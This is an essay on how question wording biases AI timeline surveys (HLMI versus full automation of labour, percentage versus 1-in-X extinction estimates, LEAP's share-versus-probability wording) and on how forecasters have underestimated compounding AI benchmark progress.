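Experiments on wording randomly assign people to different versions of a question, so they avoid the mix of money, selection and inside knowledge that makes company heads' forecasts hard to interpret. A framing effect occurs when rewording a question changes people's answers but leaves the question logically the same. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. Only 22% of a second group preferred it when told that 400 people would die under it.

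Framing effects are the clearest evidence that people use shortcuts. Someone who worked out an AI forecast from everything she knew would give the same answer however the question was worded. If the wording changes the answer, the answer must come partly from what the wording brought to mind. Researchers can also measure this effect immediately, without waiting to see whose forecast was right.

### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

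The best-documented framing experiments on AI forecasts are in AI Impacts' surveys. Most questions go to only some of the respondents, so their samples are smaller than the survey's total. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that, of the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey, 1,714 gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about 250 answered each question about a single task, such as folding laundry.

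Each answer about timing consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve, to the three points and then averages the curves of all respondents. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away. Such answers can't be right, because anything that happens by the earlier deadline has also happened by the later one, as in the example of the accountant's job in 2030 and 2035. AI Impacts treated them as errors and removed them.

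Rewording a question does not always change the answers. AI Impacts also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for some respondents it listed reducing bias in AI models as a further example of such research. The 1,329 answers showed no detectable difference between the two versions. The wording of questions about dates has had much larger effects.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

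AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways. It asks half of the respondents how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which it calls the fixed-probabilities framing. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years, which is the fixed-years framing. Each respondent keeps the same framing throughout the survey.

The survey asks some people how many years it will take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a given chance of arriving, and others how likely it is to arrive within a given number of years. A forecaster who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the first question and "50%" to the second. But people asked for probabilities put HLMI much later. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast was 29 years among those who gave years and 46 among those who gave probabilities (Grace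 2022). In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. The same effect appeared in 2016, and it also affects the survey's other questions about timing.

Nobody has established why the two questions produce different forecasts. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities question, by asking when HLMI will become 90% likely, implies that it will at some point, while the fixed-years question makes it easy to doubt that HLMI will happen at all. The deadlines may also serve as anchors. A person who reads "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may assume that most of the change in probability happens in that range and spread her probabilities across it, when she would otherwise have said "15 years". Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

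The gap between the framings was 17 years in both 2022 and 2023, and the expected wait became 12 years shorter under each. So the two framings give very different dates for HLMI but show the same change in researchers' expectations after ChatGPT. If a wording adds about the same error every time, the error cancels out when one survey is subtracted from the next. This is a reason to trust such surveys more for changes in opinion than for dates, although it rests on only two surveys, and the effects of changes in the sample do not cancel out.

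### Every task against every occupation

A larger gap appears when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. HLMI requires machines to outdo people at every task, while full automation of labour (FAOL) requires that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, some participants got the HLMI question and 774 others got the FAOL question. The first group's forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the second group's gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116.

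The peer-reviewed version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), adds the dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) from earlier surveys. Portfolio reports the results of the survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
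| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(The 2022 date for HLMI is the recalculated one.) The gap has narrowed since 2022, but at 56 years it is still more than three times as long as the wait for HLMI.

The two dates conflict if one accepts the following argument:

1. An occupation consists of tasks. An accountant's work consists of reading invoices, asking the client about a missing one, deciding how to classify it, and so on.
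2. Once HLMI exists, machines can do each of these tasks better and more cheaply than a person.
3. If machines can do all the tasks in an occupation better and more cheaply, they can do the occupation better and more cheaply.
4. Therefore, once HLMI exists, all occupations are fully automatable.

If the argument is sound, FAOL cannot come later than HLMI, so it must be at least as likely to have arrived by any given year. It could even come earlier, because a task that isn't part of any job could delay HLMI but not FAOL, and because FAOL requires only that the machines *could be built*.

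The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A machine might beat accountants at each task separately but lose track of a client's affairs over a year, or fail to notice which task needs doing next. A defender of the argument would reply that these are also tasks, and HLMI covers every task, but respondents may not have thought of them that way. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and that it would seem to be a framing effect to the extent that the two terms refer to the same event.

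Later writers have not always kept to the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap as a framing effect, but describes HLMI as the ability to perform *most* human professions at least as well as a typical human. The gap would not be puzzling under that definition, because machines could reach a typical person's level in most professions long before they beat everyone in all of them.

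### What could explain the gap

The dates for a 10% chance help to test the explanations. In 2023 these were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, a gap of 10 years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level. Measured from 2023, the FAOL group's waits are 3.5 times as long as the HLMI group's at the 10% level and 3.9 times as long at the 50% level. The FAOL group's answers look more like the HLMI group's waits multiplied by a roughly constant factor than like the same waits with a fixed number of years added. Each forecast is close to what a constant yearly chance would produce, about 2.8% a year for HLMI and 0.7% for FAOL. At that rate, FAOL would have about a 16% chance of arriving by 2047, when HLMI has 50%.

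From their experience of testing the questions, Grace and colleagues consider it possible that respondents read "feasible" as "adopted". Both definitions explicitly ask about feasibility, not adoption, but people skim, and a question about occupations brings employers, unions and licensing boards to mind. However, if everyone had added 30 years for adoption, both FAOL dates would be 30 years later than the corresponding HLMI dates. To produce the pattern in the data, people would have to expect adoption to take much longer when the technology arrives late, or disagree widely about how long adoption takes.

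Perhaps some respondents think that a few occupations can never be automated. AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years and averages whole curves, so a minority of such answers can delay the average's 50% date. If a quarter of the FAOL group said "never" and the rest answered like the HLMI group, the average would reach 50% only when the rest reached 67%. At 2.8% a year, that would take 38 years instead of 24, which is still far short of 93.

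The physical side of work does not seem to be the main reason people forecast tasks and occupations differently. If people pictured tasks as computer work and occupations as also requiring manual work, we would expect the FAOL group to name electricians or plumbers when AI Impacts asked which existing occupation would be among the last to become automatable. The largest category of answers was computer and mathematical work, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare, which includes surgeons, with 56. AI researchers apparently think that jobs like their own will be among the last to be automated.

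Another difference is that AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group could have allowed for wars and other catastrophes. But this could explain the drop from a 50% chance by 2047 to 16% only if respondents thought disaster would prevent automation in about two-thirds of the futures in which it would otherwise have arrived by then. Few people who believed that would give a median date in 2116.

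The remaining explanation is the order of the questions. Before AI Impacts asked the FAOL group about all occupations, it asked them when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then which occupation would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group did not get these questions first. Everyone in the FAOL group had therefore just spent some minutes thinking about jobs that are hard to automate when they reached the main question.

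### Support theory

There is a theory of why this might matter. In 1994 Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events and not to the events themselves. Each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, which Tversky and Koehler call its support, s. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

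P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's main claim is that unpacking a description into its parts usually increases its support, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. In one experiment, students estimated on average a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. The true figure is above 90%, so unpacking made the estimates more accurate in this case.

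The theory can explain why unpacking FAOL into occupations makes it seem less likely and moves its forecast date later, although at first the theory seems to predict the opposite. Full automation needs *every* occupation to be automatable, so each occupation listed is a possible way for it to fail. Suppose a respondent has 5 units of support for "all occupations will be automatable by 2047" and 5 for "some will not", which gives a probability of 50%. Thinking about surgeons, then AI researchers, then a job of her own choosing might raise the support for "some will not" to 15. Her probability of full automation would fall to 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, and her median date would move later.

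To lower the forecast from 50% to 16%, unpacking would have to increase the support for failure about fivefold. In the experiment on causes of death, it raised the total by only about a quarter. The two ratios do not measure quite the same thing, but unpacking probably accounts for only part of the gap. AI Impacts could find out how much by asking half of the FAOL group about full automation first and particular occupations afterwards, or by asking the HLMI group to predict dates for a list of hard tasks before the main question.

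Another result from the survey fits the theory. AI Impacts asked 1,321 people for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. It asked 661 others for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI will cause the same outcome. Although this is only one way AI could cause it, the median was higher, at 10%, and so was the mean, at 19.4%. Naming a cause seems to have reminded people of a possibility that the broader question left vague.

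If the gap between HLMI and FAOL is partly a matter of what comes to mind, one would like to know which group had the better picture. Answers about single tasks suggest that the HLMI group overlooked some obstacles. Researchers in 2023 gave a 50% chance of AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of those with a million-dollar Millennium Prize, within 27. Machines that can do every task can do the hardest one, so HLMI should not come before the last task on the list. Yet the HLMI forecast was 24 years. (Since mathematicians hardly ever solve such problems, some respondents may not have counted this as a task of human workers.)

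A different calculation favours the HLMI group. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would need fifteen more at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to HLMI's 24 and far from FAOL's 93. But a projection for one area is weak evidence about the slowest area, which determines when machines can do everything. Both tests compare the researchers' opinions with one another, so neither shows which date is right.

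### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The most extreme effect of a question's format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and concerns the risk of human extinction. The institute surveyed 912 college-educated members of the public alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, brought together experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022. When these respondents from the public answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6% and above the superforecasters' 1%.

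In a follow-up with the same sample, the institute asked people to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first showed them ten examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

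The institute changed both the examples and the format of the question, so the result doesn't prove anchoring, as many readers think it does. People who saw 1 in 10 million may have stayed near it, just as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects stayed near the number on the wheel of fortune, but the format alone could also have had a large effect. Written as a percentage, 1 in 15 million is 0.00000667%, which hardly anyone would think of typing. A person who believes that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that feels like an ordinary percentage. If she has no particular number in mind, she may be using both scales to express the same vague belief.

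An experiment to separate the two explanations would need four groups. Two would see examples of rare events, and two would see common ones, such as rolling a five with a die. In each pair, one group would answer in percentages and the other in the 1-in-X format. If people anchor on the examples, those who see rare events will give much lower answers in either format. If people have trouble writing small numbers as percentages, the format will affect their answers whichever examples they see. Both explanations could be true, and the second problem would be easier to fix. According to a comment on the institute's research plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, the work consists of measuring how reliably forecasters handle small probabilities and finding formats that reduce their errors.

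The example list at least gives the lower figure a concrete meaning. An answer of 1 in 15 million means that humanity is less likely to die out this century than a random baby is to become president, while an answer of 5% means that extinction is about as likely as rolling a given number on a twenty-sided die. Many people might reject one or both of these statements if they saw them side by side.

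It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. Grace and colleagues cite it as a caveat to their own survey, which asked for percentages and got a median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. They think AI researchers' quantitative training might weaken the effect. They also note that the researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so further examples of small risks would probably not have drastically lowered those researchers' answers. That is a reasonable guess, but the effect could be a thousand times weaker among researchers and still change their answers by a factor of several hundred.

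### When a share is reported as a probability

A reader can also misunderstand a forecast because its publishers restate the question, as happened with *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report from the panel of that name (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some modern homes. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

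The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to this wording in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), using an election as an example. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning, and his chance might well be 90%.

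Shares and probabilities are connected, but a reader cannot get from one to the other without more information. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 70% of panellists to recognise it as rapid. If it does not, she expects 15% to call it rapid anyway, because people disagree about what counts. Her expected share is

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 15% = 20.5%

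which is twice her probability. The two numbers are sure to match only if the panel will be unanimous, so that each scenario gets either all the votes or none.

A co-author of the report, replying in a personal capacity, at first defended the use of probabilities. The institute wanted to reward accurate answers, so it needed a question that it could eventually score, and nobody can score "rapid progress" unless someone judges it. In December 2025, however, the critic noted that the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, using clumsier wording that describes what the experts were predicting. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new wording: the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

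The critic originally objected that even the "slow" scenario involves a good deal of progress and that there was no option for stagnation. Someone who expects little change from 2025 has to choose "slow" along with people who expect capable household robots, and may take the middle scenario as a hint about what is normal. The report's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true. Both may be right about how people read the question, but we can't tell from one version of the question how much its options influenced the answers. The author said that LEAP includes experiments on framing and that the institute would publish more about them.

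### What the surveys are still good for

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers worry that AI Impacts' survey is biased towards alarm by the framing of its questions and by funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement known for its concern about AI disasters. The published dates do not fit this concern well. AI Impacts averages the fixed-years answers into its main forecast, which moves the date for high-level machine intelligence later. It also reports the forecast for full automation of labour, which makes AI look much less urgent. The bias arises mostly when other people quote only the earlier date.

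A more useful response is to report the disagreement between the answers. In his analysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski points out that turning individual answers into a single curve requires several judgement calls. He proposes pooling the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL) and showing their spread, instead of choosing one question for the headline.

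A rough calculation can combine the two 2023 forecasts by treating each as a constant yearly chance, as above, and giving them equal weight. The pooled probability that machines can do all human work by 2047 is then about 33%, halfway between 50% and 16%. It reaches 25% in about 2040, 50% in about 2067 and 75% in about 2129. A planner who had seen only the HLMI date would be much too confident that the change will come around mid-century, while one who had seen only the FAOL date might think it safe to leave the matter to later generations.

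Equal weighting is also a judgement call. A reader who suspects that the FAOL group was predicting adoption has reason to give its 2116 forecast less weight when asking what machines will be able to do. If she wants to know when people will lose their jobs, the FAOL group's answers may be more useful, because adoption is part of that question.

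## Underestimating growth that compounds

After settling what a question means, a forecaster still has to judge how fast AI is improving. Some of the quantities she needs grow by a constant percentage, like savings that earn compound interest. People tend to underestimate where such growth leads, an error called exponential growth bias. This bias is a plausible explanation when forecasts of AI progress prove too slow, as many forecasts of test scores have since 2021. A forecaster can also underestimate progress because she misreads scores that have a ceiling of 100%, or because she compounds correctly at an outdated rate. If growth is about to slow down, however, extending the curve will make her forecast too high.

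### How people misjudge compound growth

If an amount A grows by a fraction r every year, then after t years

value = A × (1 + r)^t

At 7% a year, $100 grows to about $1,497 after 40 years (100 × 1.07^40). Someone who adds $7 a year expects $380. Most people in an experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) made roughly this mistake, expecting savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

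In the best-known experiment, from 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 between 1970 and 1974, and asked them to predict its value in 1979. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so five more years of the same growth gives about 22,000. Ninety per cent of the subjects predicted less than half of that.

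They may have had a point, because few real pollution indices multiply by 150 in five years, and a person who expects the authorities to step in could reasonably answer 2,000. The savings question is better evidence of a bias because, with a fixed interest rate, it has only one right answer.

The errors in these experiments had a regular pattern. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people's answers fitted a constant growth factor that was too low. If the true factor is e^b per period, they continued the series with a factor of

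α × e^(βb)

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and arrives at about 400 in 1979. A straight line through the last two points, which adds 93 a year, would give 613. So these subjects did worse than if they had thought in straight lines. As the paper's title indicates, showing them more of the series did not help.

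Stango and Zinman's *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) defines exponential growth bias as a tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them by intuition. It found that households with more of the bias borrow more and save less, after accounting for many other differences between households. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, also by Stango and Zinman, the typical consumer underestimated a loan's interest rate by about 30 percentage points when the payments implied an annual rate of 50%.

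People seem to extend straight-line trends well. When Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue patterns of dots, their extensions of straight lines were precise and largely unbiased. How growth is presented also affects how much people underestimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, told one group the growth rate and another the doubling time, and the group given the doubling time showed much less bias. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reduced the error considerably by showing a shrinking series instead of a growing one. For AI, this might mean plotting the falling price of a task instead of the rising number of tasks that a dollar buys.

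None of these experiments was about AI, and most AI researchers have far more practice with exponential curves than the average borrower. Researchers usually plot these curves on a logarithmic axis, which turns constant percentage growth into a straight line. But people who overestimate their skill with exponential growth may still misjudge it. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people overrate their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, even with a spreadsheet.

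### Scores that stop at 100%

Most AI forecasts that have come due concern benchmark scores, and these cannot grow by a constant percentage for long. A score of 60% can't double. It is therefore a mistake to extend such scores as exponentials, but reading progress off in percentage points is also misleading. A better scale for many purposes is the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the share of questions answered correctly, so p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of right answers for each wrong one.

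| Score | Right answers : wrong answers | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 : 49 | −3.89 |
| 4% | 1 : 24 | −3.18 |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 1 : 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 : 1 | 2.94 |

Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, which is close to the 0.81 increase from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% adds as many percentage points as going from 2% to 4%, but it raises the log-odds by only 0.20. Going from 50% to 95% raises them about four times as much as going from 2% to 4%.

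Suppose that AI systems start at 2% on an accounting benchmark and that their log-odds rise by exactly 1 every year. Their scores in successive years will be 2%, 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75%, 89% and 96%. This steady growth in log-odds looks like slow progress for the first two years, then sudden progress, then slow progress again. A forecaster who assumes that each year will add as many points as the last will guess far too low near the bottom of the scale and too high near the top. If she sees the score go from 2% to 5% and adds three points a year, she will predict 17% four years later, but the score will be 75%. If she then sees it go from 53% to 75% and adds another 22 points, she will predict 97% for the following year, but the score will be 89%.

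There is a reason to expect log-odds to rise steadily when ability compounds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out the formula behind these estimates. For a system with a 50% horizon h and a task that takes a person time t,

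log-odds of success = slope × ln(h ÷ t)

If h doubles at regular intervals, ln h rises by a constant amount each time. The log-odds of success on any particular task also rise by a constant amount, provided the slope stays the same. Exponential growth in task length therefore produces an S-shaped curve in test scores. Real benchmarks follow this curve only roughly, because they mix easy and hard questions, which stretches it out, and because faulty questions can put the real ceiling well below 100%.

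### What happened to forecasts of test scores

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes one of the first contests to collect forecasts of AI capabilities. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered forecasters on the platform Hypermind $5,000 in prizes per question to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. These included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Both are now too easy for the leading models, but at the time the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

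Misreading the scale explains only part of the error on MATH. The actual gain was more than seven times the expected gain in percentage points, and still about four times as large in log-odds (2.61 against 0.67). Bad luck also contributed. The paper reporting the 50.3% score came out on the day the question closed, so the same forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

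Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Steinhardt paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and the group gave roughly a 75% chance that MATH scores would still be below 50.3% in 2026. The limit therefore can't be the main explanation for the underestimate. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a base rate that might have helped. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced the test.

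The XPT, the 2022 tournament on long-run risks, allows a comparison between experts and superforecasters, who have been highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-run political and economic questions. It had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*), who could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about AI test results. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved.

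| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result surprised both groups most, and AI systems have since improved on it. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that the systems that reached gold in 2025 all failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest, but that several systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

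These four surprises are not independent, because they all stem from the same advance in language models. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, so it would be wrong to conclude that they were simply worse at forecasting.

The same forecasters overestimated green technology in the tournament, which is further evidence against a general blindness to growth. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. People who underestimate all compound growth should have guessed too low on carbon capture as well, so the errors on AI need an explanation more specific to AI, such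 as what forecasters believed about how long recent progress would last.

### From FrontierMath to Todd's scores

Many forecasts made since 2025 have still underestimated the pace of AI progress, even though forecasters had years of rapid gains to draw on. FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) reports that in 2025 its median expert expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

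Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, published this review on 24 October 2026 and included his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already scored higher than that a year earlier. He had predicted 23% by the same date on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. That was well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to be 3 hours by the end of 2026, which AI reached in April. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thought in October that this was on track.

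In Todd's overall ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did so less. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen. Three of his own five formal forecasts were within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

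The ranking is informative, but LEAP's panellists answered defined questions with numbers, while company heads mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, so someone has to choose which remarks to count. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and a finding that others were too slow favours his earlier view, though he also criticises himself. The review covers about eighteen months of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually gave high numbers would have done well, so it can't show that company heads will be nearly right if progress slows.

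Todd's account of his own mistakes is more useful for finding the cause. He says he didn't fully appreciate the scale problem and hadn't seen that a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to one from 10% to 20%. He also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He corrected both by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. The first was an arithmetic mistake, but choosing a midpoint between the trends may have been reasonable at the time, even though it turned out badly.

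The 421 people who took the AI Digest survey about progress in 2025 did better. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, an unusually fast timeline. Epoch AI lists their median forecasts and the outcomes for several benchmarks. Calculating the gains in log-odds from those scores changes how wrong each group appears.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Expected gain in log-odds | Actual gain in log-odds |
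| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 |

In percentage points, the 20-point miss on Cybench is almost three times as large as the 7-point miss on SWE-bench Verified. In log-odds, the two misses are proportionally about equal, because progress on Cybench was nearly twice what forecasters expected and progress on SWE-bench Verified was about half what they expected. This calculation is approximate because the starting scores for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which about a third of the participants did not know about when they answered.

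Epoch AI's reading of some participants' explanations suggests that the two misses had different causes. On Cybench, several participants had just remarked that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. They also thought that AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. This is generally true, but at 72% AI was already past the steepest part, so each further point would take more progress than the one before. Epoch AI also found that the many models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% left very little room for the real ceiling to be lower than 100%.

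### An old rate or a straight line?

When AI advances faster than forecast, people often cite exponential growth bias as the first explanation. METR's time horizon has no upper limit, which avoids the scale problem and makes it a good case for testing this explanation.

Forecasters asked in spring 2026 started from an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours and expected about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. With about eight months to go, this means

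8 ÷ log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 8 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 6.8 months

for each doubling. In its original study METR had found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 onwards. More recent estimates were much faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. At a doubling every four months, 1.5 hours would become 6 hours by the end of the year.

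Different shortcuts would lead to different forecasts from the same figures. Suppose the horizon had been doubling every four months up to the spring. It would then have been about 45 minutes four months earlier and about 22 minutes eight months earlier.

| Way of reaching the forecast | Horizon at end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Compounding at one-fifth of the true rate (β = 0.2, as in the early experiments) | 2.0 hours |
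| Adding the same number of minutes as in the previous eight months | 2.6 hours |
| Adding minutes at the pace of the previous four months | 3.0 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.0 hours |

The forecast of 3.4 hours is closest to what a seven-month doubling time would give. A straight line could also produce it, but only if the forecaster extended the last month's gain, which no one can measure because new models arrive too irregularly. The bias seen in the early experiments would have produced a much lower figure. So these forecasters probably assumed repeated doubling but used the wrong doubling time.

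That would be anchoring on a past growth rate, METR's seven-month doubling time. Schonger and Sele's experiment fits this explanation, since people make smaller errors with compound growth when it is stated in doubling times, as METR's results are. A forecaster who adopts a published doubling time avoids most of the mathematics but also adopts any error in the rate.

However, a careful person might prefer the older figure because it covers a longer period, and a few unusual models can distort a short one. According to Hadshar's summary of the XPT, some participants cited impressive recent progress as a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. Others replied that this anchored too much on the recent past and too little on the longer view. Either rate can be an anchor, so using one of them doesn't by itself show that a forecaster is biased.

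Someone who gave both trends equal weight, as Todd often did in early 2025, would have expected about 1.6 doublings in eight months, reaching a horizon of about 4.5 hours. Forecasting 3.4 hours means giving the faster trend almost no weight, even though it had held for roughly two years. That is hard to justify as caution unless the forecasters had specific reasons to expect a slowdown.

An outdated starting point made the forecast worse. If AI reached 3 hours in April, as Todd says, the figure of 1.5 hours was already too low in the spring or became so within weeks. Eight months of growth from 3 hours would give about 6.6 hours at the old rate and 12 at the faster one. Starting from the latest figure would therefore have nearly doubled the forecast, even with the wrong doubling time. Epoch AI suspects a similar problem in the AI Digest survey, where some forecasters may have started from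 old figures that the survey supplied.

Two changes to the questions would test this explanation. The first is to ask for a second forecast, for the end of 2027. By then, doubling every seven months would take 3.4 hours to about 11, while a straight line through 1.5 and 3.4 hours would reach only about 6. The second is to show everyone both doubling times but vary the order. If people who see "seven months" first give lower forecasts than people who see it second, anchoring must be part of the cause.

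### Curves that bend

Forecasters can also make the opposite error and extend a curve that is about to flatten. After the surprise on MATH in 2022, forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* predicted too high a score for June 2023. Their median forecast was 76.3%, but the result was 69.6%, just below the middle 50% of their probability distribution. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than expected on one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether image classifiers withstand pictures altered to fool them.

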